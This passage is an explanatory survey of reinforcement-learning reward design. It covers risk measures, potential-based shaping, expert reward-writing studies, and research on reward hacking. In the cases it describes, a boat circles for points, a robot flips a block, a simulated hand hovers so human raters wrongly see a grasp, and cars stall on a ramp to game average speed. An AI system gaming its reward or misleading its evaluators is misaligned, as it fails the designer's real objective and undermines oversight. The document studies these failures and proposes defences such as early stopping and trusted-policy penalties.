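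Some runs earned nothing, which is a poor result at any risk level. Errors in the estimated returns can give the agent an initial stock at which all actions look equally good, so it moves at random. While it does, dividing by the discount factor makes its shortfall grow until no reward could make it up.

In a second grid, the agents maximised the average of their best runs instead. When that average covered the best 10% of runs or fewer, they took the riskiest path, which had a one-in-eight chance of the highest possible return. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that this objective could be useful in scientific searches, where one excellent solution is valuable and failures do little harm.

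Several other experiments use mazes with a short route through a dangerous cell and a longer safe route. In Luo and Delage's maze, each step subtracts 1 point, and the dangerous cell adds random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. The noise does not change the expected return, so the short route is best on average. In the worst tenth of cases, however, it loses about 53 points, far more than a few extra steps would.

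The standard policy-gradient method for CVaR failed to learn a reasonable policy in the maze because it learns only from the worst runs. With 20 runs per update and a level of 10%, it uses two and discards the rest, including any that found a good route. If the two worst runs both wander until time runs out, they can have the same return, which leaves no difference to learn from. Luo and Delage added a second term that learns from every run, and over ten training runs their agent settled reliably on the long, safe route.

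*Return Capping* (2025) takes a simpler approach. It keeps all the runs but caps each run's total reward at a target, and at each step the agent receives the change in its capped total. In Luo and Delage's maze this also produced high returns, but some of the runs did not end up on the safe route. *Return Capping* also points out that the maze's design affects how hard the test is. In one earlier version, the short route took 9 steps and the safe one 11, so an agent had little reason to get stuck on the short route.

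The choice of risk measure affects training even when every measure favours the same route. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) compared several penalties on the spread of results in a maze. Variance and semi-variance, which counts only results below the mean, made the updates so noisy that the agents did not learn the safe route. Agents trained with any of the other measures learned it, including those trained with semi-standard deviation, the square root of semi-variance.

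*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) shows the effect of the objective more clearly. It uses planners, programs that search ahead for a good action instead of training a policy. In a similar maze, three planners that maximised expected return averaged 60 to 62 catastrophic outcomes, while two that used CVaR averaged 1.32 and 0.

### Plans that stop looking best midway

Some risk-sensitive objectives are time-inconsistent, which means that a plan can be best at the start but no longer preferred partway through. In the task with two rewards, with λ at 3, the best plan is to pick the opposite of what chance gives. But once chance has given 1, the agent is choosing between a certain 1 and a certain 0. Neither involves any risk, so an agent that applies the same objective again will pick 1. If it always reconsiders, it will pick 1 every time, which, judged from the start, scores 0.75 instead of 1.

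Whether the agent should keep to its plan depends on why the designer cares about variance. A fund manager who has promised thousands of clients similar results has a reason to follow the plan in every account. If an agent will run only once, following the plan means giving up a reward of 1 to bring its result closer to that of a run that never happened.

CVaR can lead to the same conflict, because the worst tenth of all runs, as judged at the start, differs from the worst tenth of the outcomes still possible after some good luck. An agent will follow its original plan if it keeps its original target and a record of its rewards, but it may deviate if it chooses a new target midway. Exponential utility without discounting avoids the problem because past rewards do not affect its ranking of futures.

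Another solution is to apply the risk measure at every step instead of once to the total. Writing ρ (rho) for the measure, the score becomes

ρ(r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …)))

Dynamic risk applies a risk measure recursively at each step, while static risk applies it once to the total return. Dynamic risk has its own Bellman equation, so the best policy needs no memory and remains best when the agent replans later. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) gives a learning method for dynamic risk. The method averages over the agent's own random choices before applying the risk measure, because otherwise exploration would count as risk and the agent might explore too little.

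Luo and Delage note that static risk is easier to interpret than dynamic risk. For example, suppose an agent receives 1 for each of ten fair coins that lands heads. At a level of 50%, static CVaR is the average of the worst half of all runs, about 3.8. Dynamic CVaR takes the worst half of each coin toss, which is always tails, so its value is 0. The agent plans as if all ten coins will land tails, although the chance is only 1 in 1,024. A designer who switches from static to dynamic risk therefore has to choose a new level, and the right one depends on how many risky steps the task contains.

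## Shaping, constants and discounting: which changes of reward alter the best policy

Two Markov rewards can rank all trajectories the same way and still differ a lot in how they reward individual steps. Designers use this freedom because an agent rarely reaches a reward at the goal by chance. Suppose a robot must press the correct one of two buttons ten times in a row and gets a reward only at the end. If it presses at random, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. With twenty presses, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

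The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent. Some additions leave the best policy unchanged, but others make a different policy best, often one the designer would not have chosen.

### Multiplying rewards and adding constants

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Learning can still suffer, as it did when Wong and Campajola multiplied their simulated broker's rewards by 100. Scale also matters if the program clips rewards (cuts them off at fixed limits). In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. Limits of −1 and 1 would reduce the collision penalty to the same size as the reward for arriving.

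Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the best policy in a task that never ends, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. It can change the best policy when the agent can end the run. Suppose leaving a room gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, while staying gives 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent should leave at once. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, leaving at once returns 12 but staying forever returns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy is never to leave. Any constant above about 1.11 has this effect.

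Subtracting a constant from every reward can make an agent quit too early. At the fork, with γ at 0.9, the path was worth 5.9 and leaving was worth 1. Subtracting 1.5 from each step's reward makes the path worth about −1.1 and leaving worth −0.5, so the agent leaves.

According to Knox, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the best policy if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. This condition holds for tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps, but not for most tasks with a goal. In the room example, the designer could repair the reward by giving the agent 2 per step even after it leaves. Leaving would then be worth 10 + 20 = 30, and staying would still be worth 20.

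### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add hints without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up the bonuses over a run of T steps, discounting each one:

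[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the run goes on forever, the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the designer makes the last term zero by setting the potential of the end state to zero. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including which one is best.

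Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two sets of runs only if both sets have the same distribution of starting states. A run that starts beside the goal and one that starts far away have different values of Φ(s₀), so the shaping bonus could reverse their order.

The theorem also explains why constants are sometimes harmless. With γ at 0.9, adding 2 to every step is the same as giving every state a potential of −20, since 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. But the end state must have a potential of zero, so the bonus for the step out of the room should be 20 instead of 2. That makes leaving worth 30, as in the repair above.

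Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus depends on the state, the action and the next state but cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, adding it leads to a policy that is not optimal under the original reward. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to add such a bonus safely. But *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer knows certain facts about the transition probabilities.

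### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

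Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the work of Ng and colleagues, gives a small example of a bonus that changes the best policy. Four positions lead to a goal. Each step between positions earns a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns a total of 1. An agent that repeats this forever earns more than it could by reaching the goal.

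Klassen's repair gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus. Similarly, riding the bicycle in circles would no longer earn a net bonus, because each circle ends at the potential where it began.

When the agent discounts its rewards, leaving γ out of the bonus can give the agent a net gain for returning to where it started. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bonus is the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Going from the first position to the second and back then earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 in bonuses, because the loss comes later and is discounted. With γ in the formula, the bonuses are 2.7 and −3, and their discounted total is 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.

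### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential for a state is its value under the best policy. With γ at 0.9, these values rise from 5.90 at the fork to 10 in the last cell of the path. Under this potential, every step along the path earns a total of 0, and leaving earns 1 − 5.90 = −4.90. An agent whose estimates all start at zero only has to leave once to learn that walking is better, whereas it needed nine walks without the bonus.

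A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, so in practice she has to guess them. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid in which each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1. Their potential for each cell was minus its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, so a cell eight moves away had a potential of −10. Agents learned faster with either this potential or half of it than with no shaping.

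In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent given a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. For many ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. A potential is therefore a first guess at the values, which the agent corrects with experience. A bad guess can slow training a lot, but it does not change which policy is best.

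### The same best policy can be harder to learn

An agent may fail to learn the best policy even when a change of reward leaves that policy unchanged. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to find the path by trial and error and remember it. They changed the reward in several ways and tested E3B, a bonus for seeing something new within a run. The table gives success rates for agents that used RetNet, a type of memory network.

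| Reward | Without E3B | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16% | 56% |
| Small penalty for stepping off the path | 0% | 55% |
| Tiny reward for re-entering known cells | 7% | 55% |
| Reward for progress along the path | 75% | 61% |

The penalty was only 1/128 per step, and an agent that knew the path would never incur it, so it didn't change the best policy. But an agent can only find the path by making mistakes. With the penalty and no novelty bonus, all six types of network that Malegaonkar and colleagues tested had a success rate of zero.

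E3B is not potential-based, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. It still helped the failing agents that could remember the path, but it made RetNet worse when the reward already tracked progress. Designers can use the theorem of Ng and colleagues to identify bonuses that preserve the best policy, but they have to find out which ones help.

### The discount factor as a design choice

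Changing the discount factor can reverse a choice between two plans, as it did at the fork. Suppose a driving agent makes ten decisions a second. Overtaking a lorry earns a reward of 1 now but makes the agent miss its exit 30 seconds (300 steps) later, for a penalty of 5. With γ at 0.99, the discounted penalty is 5 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.25, so the agent overtakes. With γ at 0.999, it is about 3.7, so the agent stays behind the lorry.

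Knox recommends working out how far ahead a reward falls to 10% of its value. At ten steps a second, the answers are:

| Discount factor | Time until a reward counts for 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds |
| 0.999 | 3.8 minutes |

Knox also distinguishes the task's discount factor, which determines how the designer scores a policy, from the learning algorithm's, which engineers often lower to make training more stable. Lowering it makes the agent optimise something further from the task's objective. For tasks that end, he advises leaving the task undiscounted, because people don't judge outcomes by exponential discounting and an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. With a reward of −1 per step, for example, that return is minus the number of steps taken.

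### How experts write reward functions

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning do the same for a 200-step version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid with food and water. The agent's task is to avoid hunger, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

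A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added shaping. The best policy under the final reward function was the right one in 83% of cases when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that participants scored how good each state was without considering how the scores would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable on its own. The agent can keep collecting 0.3 per step there, while going to the food risks several steps in a row at −1. This is much like the room where the agent earned 2 for staying.

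Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one learning set-up. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout. For 15 of them, an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the agent spent 138,092 of a million training steps not hungry under an earlier reward, compared with 1,031 under the final one.

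In a larger test, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). All these results come from one small grid world, but good rewards should be easy to write there.

### Rewards for limited agents

In Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiment, an agent with limited time to learn did best on the designer's measure when its reward differed from that measure. Booth and colleagues give this reward in full. Besides the small penalties for hunger, it gave the agent 1 for being thirsty but not hungry and 0.5 for being neither, although the designer valued the two states equally. This is not potential-based shaping, so the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

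The best reward may depend on the agent's discount factor and learning algorithm. In tests by Booth and colleagues, the best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 gave 0.5 when the agent was not hungry and −0.05 when it was. At a discount factor of 0.5, the best reward gave 1 only when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 whenever it was hungry. For PPO and another policy-gradient algorithm, none of the 107 rewards tested beat the designer's own measure.

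A designer who tunes a reward to her agent therefore needs to keep the original measure for judging the results, as Sorg proposed. Knox advises writing the shaping as a separate function and plotting both returns during training, so she can see if the shaped return rises while the true one falls. Knox and several co-authors reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and found shaping in 13. They examined eight of these in full, and none described which rewards were shaping and which defined the task.

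### Checking a reward against preferences

A designer can also check a reward before training by comparing its ranking of a few runs with her own. In the same review, seven of the nine driving rewards that could be tested this way gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

Muslimani and colleagues turned this check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The three outcomes and the gamble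 form six pairs. The reward and the person agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient as long as the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

In one study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the food and water grid. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient.

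Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight weights in the reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% otherwise. The groups had only six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow, and participants made an average of 44 adjustments each with the coefficient and 50 without it.

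The score also needs enough comparisons to be useful. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study using a racing game, the score needed about 100 comparisons to predict the judge's preferences among trained agents clearly better than chance.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose choosing the comparisons more carefully. The designer first lists her aims and asks why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", because avoiding traffic is only a way to save time. She then picks measurable outcomes, such as the length and cost of a trip, and a program finds their weights by asking her to compare invented trips. If she prefers 15 minutes for $8 to 20 minutes for $5, a minute must be worth at least 60 cents to her. The program chooses each question to rule out about half of the remaining weights, so she has few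 questions to answer when there are few outcomes. But one careless answer could permanently rule out the right weights. Shi and Knox have so far worked out only the theory.

### Learning a dense reward from images

A hand-written reward for progress is often hard to use with real robots because it needs exact positions that only a simulator can supply. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict such a reward from two camera images and a written description of the task. They used 24 simulated tasks, such as opening a door, and a simulated copy of their own robot picking up a cube. They included both expert and random behaviour in the training data so that the model would also give sensible scores when a robot was doing badly.

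The model learned to predict which of two situations had the higher hand-written reward. On new data, it ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did worse on larger differences, partly because a robot that has just dropped an object can look almost the same as one still holding it.

Krack and colleagues train on rankings because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but other changes that preserve the ranking of situations can alter it. Suppose one plan passes through situations that score 0 and 10, and another passes twice through a situation that scores 4. Ignoring discounting, the first plan is better, with a total of 10 against 8. If the model scores the middle situation 6 instead of 4, it still ranks all three situations correctly, but the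 second plan is now better, with 12 against 10. The participants who scored states one at a time had the same difficulty.

If the designer can also detect when the robot has finished the task, she could reward only completion and use the model's score as a potential. Errors in the score could then slow the robot's learning, but they would not change which policy is best.

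## Why optimising an imperfect reward goes wrong: cases and theory

Errors in the reward itself, unlike errors in a potential, can change which policy is best. The agent may then do worse by the designer's standards as it gets better at earning reward. Researchers call the reward the designer wrote the proxy reward, and a reward that would capture her intended objective the true reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward while failing the intended objective.

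### The boat race and other cases

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race, but they rewarded it with the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. It could not have scored as high by completing the course normally, so further training would not have led it to finish the race.

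The researchers had assumed that players who scored high would also finish the race, which is probably true of people who are already trying to finish. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, classify the targets as a shaping reward that is not potential-based. The boat could collect the same bonus on every lap, much like the agent that rode its bicycle in circles.

Krakovna and her co-authors had collected about 60 such cases by 2020. In one, from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. That face is high when the block is stacked, but also when the block is upside down, and the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. This is a failure for anyone who wants the blocks stacked, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it counts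 as a success if the aim is only to test whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward.

Other designers leave out a penalty. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions a 2020 hide-and-seek game in which the hiding agents were not penalised for leaving the play area, so they learned to run away from the seekers endlessly.

A reward can fail because it mismeasures the right goal. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, which looked to them like a grasp. OpenAI had suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but in this experiment the human feedback itself rewarded the wrong behaviour.

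An agent can also exploit a fault in its simulator. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the video game Riverraid for keeping their plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by triggering a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on. *Specification gaming examples in AI* describes an agent that trained in a simulation generated by a neural network and found movements that made monsters' fireballs vanish. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulators too, because they stem from a false assumption about the environment. For example, the designer of a traffic system may unthinkingly assume that the routing software has no security holes.

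### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Similar errors appear in published research on driving. Of the nine reward functions that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) could test in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, most scored a crash higher than staying parked. For all nine, they also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher than driving.

The calculation uses the continuity axiom. In the earlier example, the reward is 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving and parking are then equally good when the car completes five trips for every crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, this means one crash every 55 km. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would need a crash penalty of about a million.

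By this test, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver. One of the nine was written for a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

Knox and colleagues accept that a very large crash penalty can teach an inexperienced agent never to drive. They propose treating a lower penalty as temporary shaping, where the designer starts with a small penalty and raises it to its true value as the agent improves.

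They found no loophole as blatant as the boat's. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error, so they would probably have noticed a car driving in circles. But subtler flaws remained, and one team reported that its reward made the car always try to stay in the centre of the track, even when that was not the best line. A reward can also count the same harm twice, for example by penalising both collisions and repair costs.

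### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can rule out such failures in advance. They call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and no change of policy can raise its expected return while lowering the true one. An unhackable proxy can still give equal expected returns to two policies whose true expected returns differ.

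Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The values in the table are for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True values | Proxy values | Two choices ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic only; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom; kitchen only |

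Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy reward does no harm, but leaving out the bedroom as well makes the proxy hackable. Treating all three rooms as equal is safe unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two together.

These safe cases disappear if the robot can choose at random. For example, suppose the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5 has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 1.5. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

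Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so each reward can be pictured as a flat surface over the space of possible behaviour. Unless the two surfaces slope in the same direction or one is level, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other.

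A designer can still multiply the true reward by a positive number or add potential-based shaping, since neither changes the ranking of policies, but she can't safely simplify the reward. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because small changes to a policy in every direction are still possible. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite, as it was for the robot that never chose at random, but most learning algorithms try random actions as they learn.

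Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts every pair of policies that the simplified reward ranks in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find them. An agent learning to wash dishes could in principle find a policy that solves climate change but earns no reward, and the definition counts this even though it doesn't matter in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee that optimising a simplified reward is harmless, but it doesn't show how often doing so causes harm.

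### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Optimising a proxy reward often helps at first, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how it stops helping.

Suppose a robot divides a ten-hour shift between scrubbing floors, polishing windows and standing idle. Its owner values an hour on floors at 2 and an hour on windows at 1, but the proxy reward swaps these values.

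| Stage of training | Floors | Windows | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 6 | 6 |
| No idle time left | 2 hours | 8 hours | 0 hours | 18 | 12 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 0 hours | 10 hours | 0 hours | 20 | 10 |

At first, the quickest way to raise the proxy reward is to spend idle hours on windows. The owner benefits too, because even windows are worth more to her than idling. Once no idle hours remain, the robot can raise the proxy reward further only by moving hours from floors to windows, and each hour moved lowers the owner's reward by 1. If she watched both rewards during training, she would see them rise together for most of it.

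Every policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided shape, and the point's coordinates are how often each state-action pair occurs. Training starts from a point inside the shape and moves it in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. As long as the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90°, the true reward rises too. When the point reaches a face of the shape, where some frequency has hit zero, it has to turn and move along that face. The true reward may then keep rising or start to fall. Each further face forces another turn that could make the true reward fall, so the risk grows with the amount of optimisation.

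The angle is measured after removing anything that can't affect how the rewards rank policies, such as an equal bonus for every hour. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies identically. For the robot, the angle is 60°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it, using grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended the two to make proxies at increasing distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The falls tended to be larger for more distant proxies, and the number of states made no significant difference. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

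### Stopping early

The geometry also suggests when to stop. The designer first chooses θ, the largest angle she thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. She then tracks how much proxy reward the agent gains for each unit of change in its behaviour. She stops when this rate drops below sin θ times the highest rate possible in any direction. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

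For the robot, θ is 60° and sin θ is 0.87. Moving an hour from idling to windows raises the proxy reward by 2, the highest rate possible. Moving an hour from floors to windows changes behaviour by the same amount but gains only 1, or 50% of the highest rate. This is below 87%, so training stops when the idle time runs out, which is also when the true reward reaches its peak of 12.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any fall in true reward if θ is large enough, and it did so in all their experiments. But it also stops runs that would have kept improving. If the robot's proxy had been right all along, the owner would have lost 2 of a possible 20 by stopping. The average loss in the experiments ranged from about 10% of the true reward in random environments to 44% in a grid with a cliff. The designer must also estimate θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if she sets it too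 low. The rule therefore suits tasks where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed improvement.

### Sudden drops in more capable agents

The robot's true reward falls gradually, so its owner might notice in time. Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that the fall can also be abrupt. They wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulated tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

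| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Fall in true reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | None |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Sudden |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Sudden |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Sudden |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | None |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Sudden |
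| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | None |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | None |
| Insulin doses | Health risk instead of cost | Gradual |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. Small networks learned to merge, slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Suppose nine cars drive at 100 km/h while a tenth waits. The average speed of all ten is 90 km/h. If the tenth car merges and everyone drives at 85 km/h, the average falls, although all ten cars now reach their destinations.

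Training length also mattered. When the Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward did not fall as networks grew, but it rose and then fell as training continued.

Some of these results depend on whose objective is treated as the true reward. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. A health official might call that good policy. The true reward fell because Pan and colleagues included the political damage from restricting people before many were visibly ill. In the insulin task, larger networks made dangerous lows in blood sugar less likely but used more insulin, which was a failure only for a patient trying to minimise spending.

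In most of the tasks, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, both early in training and when the proxy reward was highest, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have had little reason to worry.

Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which random scores would do 50% of the time. Every detector they reported in detail scored below 60% on at least one of five tests. Each test covered only 10 to 23 policies, so even the better scores are uncertain.

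### Staying close to a trusted policy

A trusted policy can also limit what the agent learns in the first place. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers choose proxies that work for the behaviour they have in mind. Average speed, for example, is a good measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally and don't stop indefinitely on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under a trusted policy, and reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than that policy achieves.

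They prove a lower bound on the improvement over the trusted policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the trusted policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the agent's visits to states and actions differ from the trusted policy's. It is 1 for an agent that switches from an even split between two actions to always choosing one, and about 24 for an agent that raises the share of a rare action from 1% to 50%.

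Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The agent can maximise this bound by maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The bound doesn't apply if the agent does something the trusted policy never does.

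Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on three of Pan and colleagues' simulators and on a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. For the insulin task, the researchers reversed the earlier roles, so that health was the true reward and the proxy prioritised saving money. The table gives the median true reward over five runs and includes, for comparison, a simpler penalty based only on differences in the choice of action.

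| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave very poor results in every task. Training with the penalty on states and actions gave better results than the trusted policy in every task, but in the pandemic task it closed only about a tenth of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. The penalty on actions did not improve on the trusted policy in two tasks. In the insulin task, slightly smaller doses are a small change in action, but over many hours they lead to very different blood sugar levels.

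These results are for the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. A designer who can't measure it has to guess r and set the weight from that guess.

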